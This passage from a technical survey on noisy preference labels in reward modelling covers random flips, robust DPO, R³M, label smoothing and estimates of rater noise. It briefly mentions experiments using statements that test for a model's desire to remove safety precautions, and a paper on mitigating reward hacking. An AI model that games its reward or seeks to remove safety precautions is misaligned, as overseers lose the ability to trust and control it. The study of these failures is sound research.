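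The formula needs P, a frequency, but preference datasets usually hold only one label per comparison. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that one observation is not enough to recover a frequency. Xing measured how much a single label reveals, using an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much. One label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

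Reward models get round this by pooling labels from similar comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with chatbot ranking, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, N responses typically appear in only N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model predicts scores from features of the text, so labels on similar comparisons together supply the missing frequency. How accurately it estimates the gap between two scores therefore depends on how well it identifies similar comparisons.

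### What random flips do to the estimated gaps

Real raters might show both kinds of noise, hesitating over close calls and also occasionally clicking the wrong button. If random flips reverse a fraction η of Bradley–Terry labels, the share of labels favouring the better response becomes

P′ = η + (1 − 2η)σ(Δ).

A learner that ignores the flips will estimate the gap as ln[P′/(1 − P′)]. The next table shows the result when η is 10%.

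| True gap | Share favouring the better response, without flips | Share with flips | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

When 10% of labels are flipped at random, small reward gaps shrink by about a fifth, and large ones are capped at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. As a result, a disastrous response and a bad one are scored almost equally far below a good one.

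Reversed labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, which can change the ranking. Say A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 10% of labels reversed, A appears to be 2.18 above D, B 1.65 above C, and C 1.65 above D. This puts B 3.31 above D, and so ahead of A. Most labels are still correct for each pair, and more labels would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. A learner that used only the order of each pair would have no basis for ranking A against B.

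An early reward-learning system allowed for such flips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, which gives

P(rater prefers A to B) = 0.9 σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer matches the Bradley–Terry label half the time, so this is the same as reversing 5% of those labels. The paper's reason is that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better.

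The constant error term changes how the model responds to labels that strongly contradict its scores. Suppose it scores A above B by 10 and a rater picks B. The ordinary logistic loss is about 10, and its gradient, which moves the two scores closer together, is near its maximum. With the constant error term, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is more than a thousand times smaller, because a rater's mistake can now explain the label.

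Christiano and colleagues reported that their modifications helped in early experiments, but their published tests of individual components did not include the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues note that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%, and they fitted the rate to data when they tried the same idea. The logistic loss that later became standard for language models, including InstructGPT, has no term for random answers.

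A constant term can't correct errors that vary for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C but barely notice the other differences. In one version, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is correct for every pair. But if the three pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because it ranks responses by their overall share of wins, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%.

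Angluin and Laird's rule of choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements would have ranked these responses correctly. The order A, B, C conflicts with 31% of the labels, and B, A, C with 37%. The standard training method can get the order wrong where this simpler rule gets it right, because it fits the sizes of the majorities as well as their direction.

### Order and magnitude as measures of success

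PAC error is the share of new comparisons that the learner misorders. If one reward model misorders 20% of comparisons, each with a reward gap of 0.1 between the two responses, and another misorders 2%, each with a gap of 3, the second has one-tenth the PAC error. But using the first model to choose between responses would lose an average of 0.02 of reward per comparison, while using the second would lose 0.06.

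Whitfill and Slocum describe a similar conflict between two AI systems. One corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly better answers on two prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Counting wins puts the second system ahead by two to one. They prove that no training method can always find the most preferred system if it knows only which response is better in each comparison.

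Their theorem assumes noiseless labels, so it does not rule out inferring magnitudes from how often raters disagree. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that agreement measures how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with its importance. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a response with an obvious spelling error removed, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would assign both improvements about the same value.

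Sun and colleagues argue instead that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Whether that is enough depends on how engineers use the scores. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses to a prompt and outputs the one with the highest score, so only their order matters. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, a reward gap of 3 between two responses multiplies the ratio of the better one's probability to the worse one's by about 20. If random label flips have shrunk the gap to 1.83, training multiplies that ratio by only about 6.

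Engineers who need to know how strongly raters prefer a response can ask them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn from the data how large a gap each grade represents. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay for each improvement. The raters said this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary labels. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on answers on the same scale, but the result shows that the amounts were not just noise.

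Someone who only needs a reward model to rank options correctly can use a loss function that ignores the size of reward differences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) proposes a loss that, in its limiting form, counts agreements and disagreements with the labels. The paper proves that noise doesn't change which reward functions are best under this limiting loss, even if the noise rate varies between comparisons, as long as the rate stays below one half and some available reward function orders every pair correctly. The logistic loss has no such guarantee. In three simulated control tasks, models trained with a smooth version of the new loss matched or outperformed those trained with the logistic loss.

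### A guarantee for deep reward models

Angluin and Laird's theorem doesn't cover neural networks trained with the logistic loss. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that comes closer to current practice. They also measure success differently, by the average true reward lost when a system picks the response with the highest learned score instead of the truly best one. (They call this loss regret, which here describes the learner's choice and not how raters judge.)

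With N comparisons, inputs of dimension d and a true reward function of smoothness s, this loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

[d^s N^(−s/(d + 2s)) + √(ln(1/δ)/N)]^(1/(3 − 2α)).

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear people's preferences are. The best response to a prompt almost never comes close to tying with another when α is near 1, but near ties can be common when α is near 0. For d = 10 and s = 2, halving the bound takes about 128 times as many comparisons if α is near 1, and about two million times as many if α is near 0.

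For open-ended text, α is probably close to 0, because the best response nearly always has another that is almost as good, such as a trivial rewording. The bound on sampling error also grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. The theorem applies to the network that fits the labels best, but does not show that training will find it. Sun and colleagues prove a related result about predicted preference probabilities, which allows for imperfect training as long as the network comes close enough to the best fit.

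A more basic limitation is that Luo and colleagues assume the learner knows how reward gaps translate into choice probabilities. They allow several formulas besides Bradley–Terry, but under each one the chance of picking the worse response must fall to zero as the gap grows. Flips at a constant rate violate this condition, as does the 2017 error term, so the guarantee for deep reward models excludes the kind of noise for which Angluin and Laird proved theirs.

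### One rater, many labels

Both guarantees assume that labels are drawn independently. In practice, a small group of people supplies many labels (InstructGPT used about 40 contractors), and each person brings the same habits to every comparison.

How much this matters depends on where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues suggest one interpretation, in which each rater is perfectly consistent but values responses a little differently from other raters. Labels are then random only because the rater is chosen at random. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the differences in valuation follow a logistic distribution and are independent across comparisons. A rater who dislikes bullet points will dislike them every time, so independence would require something like a new rater for each comparison.

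Even a small correlation between a rater's errors can greatly reduce the effective number of labels. Suppose 40 raters, chosen at random, label 1,000 comparisons each, and the errors of any one rater have a correlation of 0.01. The 40,000 labels would then estimate an average, such as how often labels favour the longer response, only as precisely as 40,000/(1 + 999 × 0.01), or about 3,600, independent labels. However many comparisons the same 40 people labelled, that number would never exceed 4,000, so hiring more raters would help more than collecting more labels from each.

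If comparisons are assigned to raters at random, Kearns's result for uneven noise covers raters who differ only in how careless they are. Those differences can still distort magnitudes. In the experiment with the bars, log-odds rose by 0.45 per step of the gap for one participant and by 2.70 for another. If a dataset mixed these two people's labels equally, widening the gap from one step to three would raise the log-odds of the pooled labels from 1.23 to 2.16. Under a Bradley–Terry model, they would triple to 3.69. The effect resembles that of random flips, even though each person's labels follow the logistic pattern.

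With one label per comparison, researchers can't easily tell slips from lasting tastes. They could separate the two by giving some comparisons to the same rater twice and to several other raters once. A label that changes when the same person repeats the comparison suggests a slip or a close call, while a stable difference between people suggests taste.

A simulation can show what happens when labels are independent, as the noise model assumes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true rewards. It sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. Each pair received one label, drawn at random by the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of these labels differed from the noiseless ones. At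 a constant noise rate of 33.6%, the PAC formula would call for about nine times as many labels as with no noise. The noise rate in this simulation was not constant, because the errors were concentrated on pairs with similar scores.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these labels, used them for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, and measured the largest improvement in true reward that each model could produce. This peak increased nearly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.95–0.96 for noisy labels and 0.97–0.99 for noiseless ones. More labels therefore kept increasing the peak, though slowly, even when a third of them were wrong.

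They also proved that growth of this kind is possible with noisy labels, provided the labels are independent given the rewards. Their proof assumes that every pair within one group of responses is compared. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses is compared with the 773 others, so the errors in its labels average out directly. In their experiment, as in most preference datasets, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the errors could average out only because the reward model generalised from one text to another.

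The 33.6% figure depends on the scale of the large model's scores, so it is not an estimate of human error. Doubling every score would have produced fewer wrong labels without changing which responses were better. The simulated rater also had no biases beyond those in the scores, so its errors on different comparisons were independent.

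## How well can random label flips be undone in practice?

Suppose the only errors in the preference labels are the random flips that Angluin and Laird studied, which occur at a single rate η. If engineers know η, they can adjust the logistic loss so that the effect of the flips cancels out on average.

### A loss that cancels the flips

For a given comparison, let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss when the label is y, and ℓ(ȳ) the loss when the label is reversed. We want a replacement loss L whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If y is correct, this means

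(1 − η)·L(y) + η·L(ȳ) = ℓ(y).

The same equation must hold with y and ȳ exchanged, because either label could be the correct one. Solving the two equations together gives

L(y) = [(1 − η)·ℓ(y) − η·ℓ(ȳ)] / (1 − 2η).

Natarajan and colleagues (2013) introduced this correction for ordinary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to preferences and call the DPO version robust DPO.

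At η = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the observed label and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on the reversed one. The correct label appears 80% of the time, so its ordinary loss gets an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the wrong label's loss gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

When a reward model scores the better of two responses 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. At a 20% flip rate, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65, and their average over the flips is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

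The correction also restores the size of reward gaps. If a share P′ of the noisy labels favours one response, a model that minimises the corrected loss predicts a preference probability of (P′ − η)/(1 − 2η). Kearns used the same formula to recover true proportions from noisy ones.

The correction makes the loss more variable. The corrected loss on a comparison has a standard deviation of 0.67 times the score gap at η = 0.2 and 2.4 times the gap at η = 0.4. It takes more labels to average out the extra variation.

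A second difficulty appears when the model is flexible. For the logistic loss, the correction simplifies to

L = ℓ(z) − ηz/(1 − 2η),

where z is the score gap in favour of the observed label. A model that could fit every label separately would lower this loss without limit by widening every gap, including those in favour of wrong labels. The flips cancel only if the same parameters have to account for many comparisons, so a large reward model needs some restraint, such as a bound on its scores or an early end to training.

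### Why label smoothing doesn't remove the bias

Before robust DPO, engineers had tried label smoothing, which adds a little of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − η)·ℓ(y) + η·ℓ(ȳ).

This discourages the model from becoming too confident in any one label. But on average it has the same effect as flipping labels at random a second time, so the estimated reward gaps shrink further. The table shows what each loss would estimate from unlimited Bradley–Terry labels if 10% of them were flipped at random.

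| True gap | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 10 |

Smoothing keeps the correct order within each pair. It can also limit overfitting in a small sample, but it doesn't remove the bias the flips cause.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart after a single label. If the scores are equal and η = 0.2, the push is 0.5 with the ordinary loss, 0.3 with smoothing and 0.83 with the correction. When the label is wrong, the corrected loss therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction than the other two. But 80% of the labels are right and 20% are wrong, so its average push towards the correct order is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.83 = 0.5, the same as the ordinary loss gives with clean labels.

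### Correcting the prediction instead

Another approach leaves the logistic loss alone and builds the flips into the model's prediction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the loss

−ln[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η).

Up to a constant, this loss follows from the error term Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, where η was 0.05. With unlimited labels and the right η, it recovers the same reward gaps as the corrected loss.

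The two losses respond very differently to labels that contradict the model's scores. Suppose the flip rate η is 0.2 and the model scores the rejected response 10 points above the preferred one. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1.33 under Robust DPO's correction, but only about 0.0001 under the loss of Wang and colleagues, which treats the label as a flip. Wang and colleagues' loss is therefore less vulnerable to isolated errors, but correct labels will barely change a model that has become confident in a mistaken ordering.

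Wang and colleagues criticise robust DPO for requiring an exact noise rate, which engineers rarely have. They prove that their own loss still has the right optimum if the assumed rate is too high, as long as it is below one half. To prove this, they assume that raters would always agree on the better response if there were no flips.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, overestimating the noise rate does cause trouble. If the true rate is 10% and engineers assume 20%, either loss will estimate a gap of 1 as 1.44. For a gap of 3, the formula (P′ − η)/(1 − 2η) gives a preference probability of 110%, so training widens the estimated gap without limit. Underestimating is safer. If the true rate is 20% and engineers assume 10%, they will estimate a gap of 1 as 0.72, which is closer than the 0.57 they would get with no correction.

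Engineers can avoid needing η altogether with a symmetric loss, one for which ℓ(y) + ℓ(ȳ) is a constant C. Its average under random flips is

(1 − η)·ℓ(y) + η·(C − ℓ(y)) = (1 − 2η)·ℓ(y) + ηC,

so the flips rescale the loss and add a constant, but the best model stays the same. Counting disagreements is one such loss, with C = 1, and this equation then becomes Angluin and Laird's identity. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to reward modelling. The drawback is that a symmetric loss reveals only which response most labels favour. Its minimum lies at the widest gap the model allows, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

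### What robust DPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how well a policy trained with their loss will perform. With n labels and d trainable parameters, its average true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

(1/(1 − 2η))·√(d/n).

This leaves out factors for the strength of the KL penalty, the range of the rewards and the coverage of the data. The result depends on several assumptions:

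- The policy is log-linear, which means that each response has a fixed list of features and training changes only their weights. In a language model, this corresponds to training the last layer alone.
- The learner knows η. In practice, the team suggests tuning it on held-out data.
- The starting policy has good coverage, so its responses vary in every direction that the features can describe.
- Before the flips, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model or something similar.

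For a neural network in which every layer is trained, their bound on the parameter error contains an extra term that doesn't vanish as the number of labels grows.

To keep the shortfall below a fixed level, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data, the same factor as in PAC theory. However, halving the reward shortfall in this bound takes four times as many labels, whereas halving the PAC error takes about twice as many.

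They also measure success on different responses. PAC error is measured on new comparisons from the distribution that supplied the training data, while a policy's reward depends on the responses it produces after training. Those responses may be quite different from the ones in the training data, and the coverage assumption is meant to account for that difference.

### When ordinary training is enough

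Random flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them, so an uncorrected learner can still rank responses correctly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies when this happens for DPO and two related methods. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss.

The paper considers two noise models. In the first, each label flips with probability ε (η in this report's notation). In the second, raters follow a Bradley–Terry rule with the reward gap divided by ω, so a larger ω makes the labels closer to random. For its theorem, the paper converts ω into an equivalent flip rate.

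The data in the theorem are much simpler than ordinary chatbot comparisons. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, each a single token (a word or part of a word). One group of prompts calls for the first token and the other for the second. The model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere. Training changes only the last layer and stops early.

The first training step moves the decision boundary according to the difference between the average prompts labelled for each of the two tokens. On average, flips multiply this difference by 1 − 2η, which shrinks it without changing its direction. As long as the shrunken difference is larger than the sampling error, the model learns roughly the same boundary as from clean labels.

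For N labels, the theorem says that the share of new prompts the model gets wrong stays near zero up to a noise rate of

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(ln N/N) ),

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. With more labels, the tolerable noise rate gets closer to one half. Turning the formula round shows that the number of labels must grow roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)², as in the other results.

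However, the constants are impractical. The formal theorem requires the centres of the two clusters to be at least 157 degrees apart, and another condition allows an angle that wide only with more than 26 billion labels. These requirements are probably artefacts of the proof, but they mean that evidence for ordinary training at realistic sample sizes has to come from experiments.

Im and Li fine-tuned all the layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on statements Anthropic had written to test models for particular attitudes. They chose two attitudes, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades" (a concept from decision theory). They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs at each step.

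The average representations of the two groups of statements were 5.1 units apart for safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades. Accuracy on acausal trades held until a higher flip rate, while accuracy on safety precautions began falling towards chance much sooner, in an almost straight line. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups more widely and tolerated more noise. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, separated them less and tolerated less noise.

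Im and Li suggest that engineers measure this separation before training and use a noise-aware method if it is small. The measurement takes little compute, but real preference data don't come with two fixed answers. In open-ended text, the better and worse responses to a prompt may differ in many ways, so it's less obvious what the two clusters would be.

### Wrong labels as outliers

All the methods so far rely on a single noise rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are outliers. Their method, R³M, gives each label i its own adjustment δᵢ:

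P(observed label) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ).

A large positive δᵢ explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. The training loss includes a penalty of λ|δᵢ|, so that most adjustments stay at zero. For given rewards, the best adjustment is

δᵢ = max[ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0],

which the computer can calculate at almost no cost.

R³M caps the influence of each label. A label that strongly contradicts the scores pushes them with a force close to 1 under the ordinary loss, but at most λ under R³M. If λ = 0.2, a badly mislabelled comparison has about a fifth of its usual influence, while a label that the model predicts with more than 80% confidence has the same influence as before.

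Bukharin and colleagues prove that with n labels, of which s are outliers, the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of the order of s/n plus the usual sampling error. The outliers can be anywhere, so the result covers deliberate corruption as well as random errors. But the bound approaches zero as the dataset grows only if s/n does too. With random flips, s/n stays at the constant flip rate η, so the bound doesn't show that more labels will remove the error.

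The proof also sets the penalty so high that the best value of every δᵢ is zero, which makes R³M identical to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The theorem therefore shows that a small number of errors does limited harm, but it gives no reason to prefer R³M over ordinary training. Any advantage would have to be shown experimentally.

In three simulated robot tasks, the team generated labels from the true reward and added several kinds of noise. With the noisiest Bradley–Terry labels, a one-legged hopping robot trained by the ordinary method earned 36% of the return it could have earned from the true reward, and R³M raised this to 65%. When the team instead reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences, about a quarter of all labels, neither method earned more than 26% on any task.

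They also trained Llama-2 7B on human preferences about dialogue and summaries, without adding noise. Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the R³M model's dialogue to the starting model's in 64.1% of cases, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. R³M gave a nonzero adjustment to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. It also outperformed DPO when they reversed a further 10% or 20% of labels at random.

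### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Before RLHF became common, researchers had shown that neural networks can learn from extremely noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled example, they added 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits, and accuracy on correctly labelled test images still exceeded 90%.

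The random labels were uniform, so the correct digit remained slightly more common than any other, at about 10.9% of the labels for an image compared with 9.9% for each wrong digit. The team also found that heavier noise required larger datasets. With only two possible labels, the same dilution would give a noise rate of 49.5%, and the PAC formula would require about 10,000 times as many labels as with clean data, more than most preference datasets could supply.

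In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on IMDb film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to continue the first 20 tokens of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They built 10,000 training comparisons, leaving out pairs with similar rewards, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average reward after training, where the maximum is about 1.

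| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, label smoothing | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction worked best in both cases. Label smoothing helped when there was a separate reward model but made DPO worse.

The task was also easy. Robust DPO reached 0.99 after 200 training steps of 16 comparisons each. By the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, those 3,200 noisy labels are equivalent to only about 128 clean ones. A subtler preference would need far more data at the same noise rate.

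For a more realistic test, the team used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which contains human preferences about chatbot replies. They added no label flips and tried assumed noise rates from 10% to 40%. A rate of 10% worked best. With Llama-2 7B and GPT-4 as judge, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, label smoothing by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%.

Later experiments have mostly added label flips to existing datasets. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to half the labels in the helpful-harmless data and trained ordinary reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. At 10% flips, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% until the flip rate passed 30%, and fell to chance when half the labels were flipped.

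The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, so an engineer who watched only accuracy would miss most of the change. The gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a gap of 3 will halve at about 15% and a very small gap at 25%, so the smaller model roughly matched the prediction, while the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted.

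To see whether the damage mattered, Wu used the noisy reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. But even the model trained on 50% flips gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels, so without any information in the labels, its scores depended more on length.

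Some studies replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them, and the percentages are easy to confuse. Replacing half the labels in a yes-or-no dataset makes only about a quarter of them wrong, because a random label is right half the time, whereas flipping half the labels leaves no information. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomised half of their graded labels, an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. It fell to 53.2% when they randomised all the labels.

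*PaTaRM* (2025) introduces a reward model that reasons through written criteria. With half the labels flipped, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fell to chance on RewardBench, but PaTaRM did not. PaTaRM can't have learned the preferences from those labels, and the paper acknowledges that the useful rankings came from the model's earlier training.

Two methods from 2026 use structure in the data to look for wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the labelled responses, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predicted scores. The mismatch between two points is small if their texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The method only has to match a share of the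 data equal to one minus the estimated noise rate, so it leaves out labels that conflict with the predictions for similar texts.

With 20% of labels flipped, the method reduced the squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset, from 0.120 to 0.107 on a second and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a third. A standard method that corrects the predictions for an estimated flip rate lowered it only to 0.080, 0.117 and 0.083. This suggests that leaving out suspicious labels helped more than adjusting for the average noise. However, the experiment used labels that marked single responses as good or bad, so it didn't test comparisons.

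*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model so that it describes each response by non-negative features, most of them close to zero, and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. This is meant to stop the model from relying on many weak, accidental patterns. With 40,000 comparisons and 40% of labels flipped, the modified model beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as the ordinary model did with 10–20% flipped.

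Some of that lead existed before any labels were flipped. On the original labels, the Bayesian model was 5.4 percentage points more accurate on held-out data and 13.3 points more accurate on one outside benchmark. To measure resistance to noise, we would need to compare how much accuracy each model loses as the flip rate rises, as well as which one ends up more accurate.

### Noise the experimenter chose

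A computer that flips labels at random satisfies the independence assumption by construction, so these experiments test whether a method works when the assumption holds. They don't show whether human errors are independent. The assumed error rate that works best on real data also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, since it could be the setting that best limits overfitting.

The original labels also contain errors. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong at random and an experimenter flips a random 10% of all the labels, the total noise rate rises only to 30%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. Errors in the test labels make the measured drop in accuracy smaller than the real one. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and a measured drop of one point would mean a real drop of two. The 0.9-point drop that Wu measured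 would then be a real drop of 1.8 points.

A single noise rate can also have very different effects depending on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, the reward models lost nearly all of what they had learned if the reversed pairs were those with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it if they were those with the largest. By contrast, in the robot experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, reversing the clearest pairs did the most damage. Wu measured the accuracy of a reward model, while Bukharin and colleagues measured the performance of a trained robot, so neither result gives a general rule about which errors matter most.

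*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on response length. It reports results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the helpful-harmless data with DPO and with Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noisy labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model ordered correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips |
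|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length hurt DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every rate of random flips, but it was also more accurate with no flips, and at 40% it had lost slightly more accuracy (7.4 points against 6.3). When the flips depended on length, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below 50% once the rate reached 20%, so it ordered most comparisons incorrectly. Methods that learn a separate noise rate for each comparison, or that use a small set of trusted labels, are meant for errors of this kind.

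## How noisy are real preference labels, and is the noise random?

Experimenters know the noise rate when they flip labels on purpose, but nobody knows it for real preference labels because there is no list of true preferences to check them against. Researchers estimate it from how often people agree with one another or how often a trained model contradicts the labels. Their estimates for Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset range from 13% to 39%, partly because they define a wrong label differently.

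### How often raters agree

Some of the lowest recorded agreement comes from specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated AI responses to people seeking mental-health support. On one factor, boundaries, their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, so differences between the responses accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

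In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues had three people relabel 160 comparisons from the helpful-harmless dataset, with the added options of rating both responses good or both bad. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from just above 0.2 in some groups of comparisons to above 0.4 in others.

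*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes two older agreement rates from raters who had to pick a winner, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers behind the helpful-harmless dataset about 63% of the time.

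### From agreement to a noise rate

Suppose two raters each give the wrong answer with probability η, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Solving for η gives

η = ½[1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)].

The noise rate for the InstructGPT contractors comes to about 16%. By the PAC formula, this slightly more than doubles the number of labels a learner needs.

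Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is harder to interpret because it compares researchers with crowd workers. If both groups erred equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time. Learning would take about 4 times as many labels as with noise-free data in the first case, and about 15 times as many in the second.

Even with raters from a single pool, the formula gives only a minimum noise rate. If half of all comparisons are obvious and the other half are so hard that everybody guesses, two raters will agree 75% of the time. The formula will then return a noise rate of 15%, although 25% of the labels are wrong.

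Shared mistakes make the estimated noise rate too low. The formula doesn't change if we swap η and 1 − η, so two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time about some comparison agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Say raters err 16% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons, and a common misconception makes them err 84% of the time on the rest. Agreement is still 73%, but 30% of the labels are wrong. If all raters made the same mistakes, agreement would be perfect and the estimated noise rate would be zero.

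### Where the 25% figure comes from

Im and Li, among others, repeat the claim that more than 25% of the helpful-harmless dataset is noise, citing the papers by Yeh and colleagues and by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Both groups got the figure by counting labels that differed from reward models' predictions.

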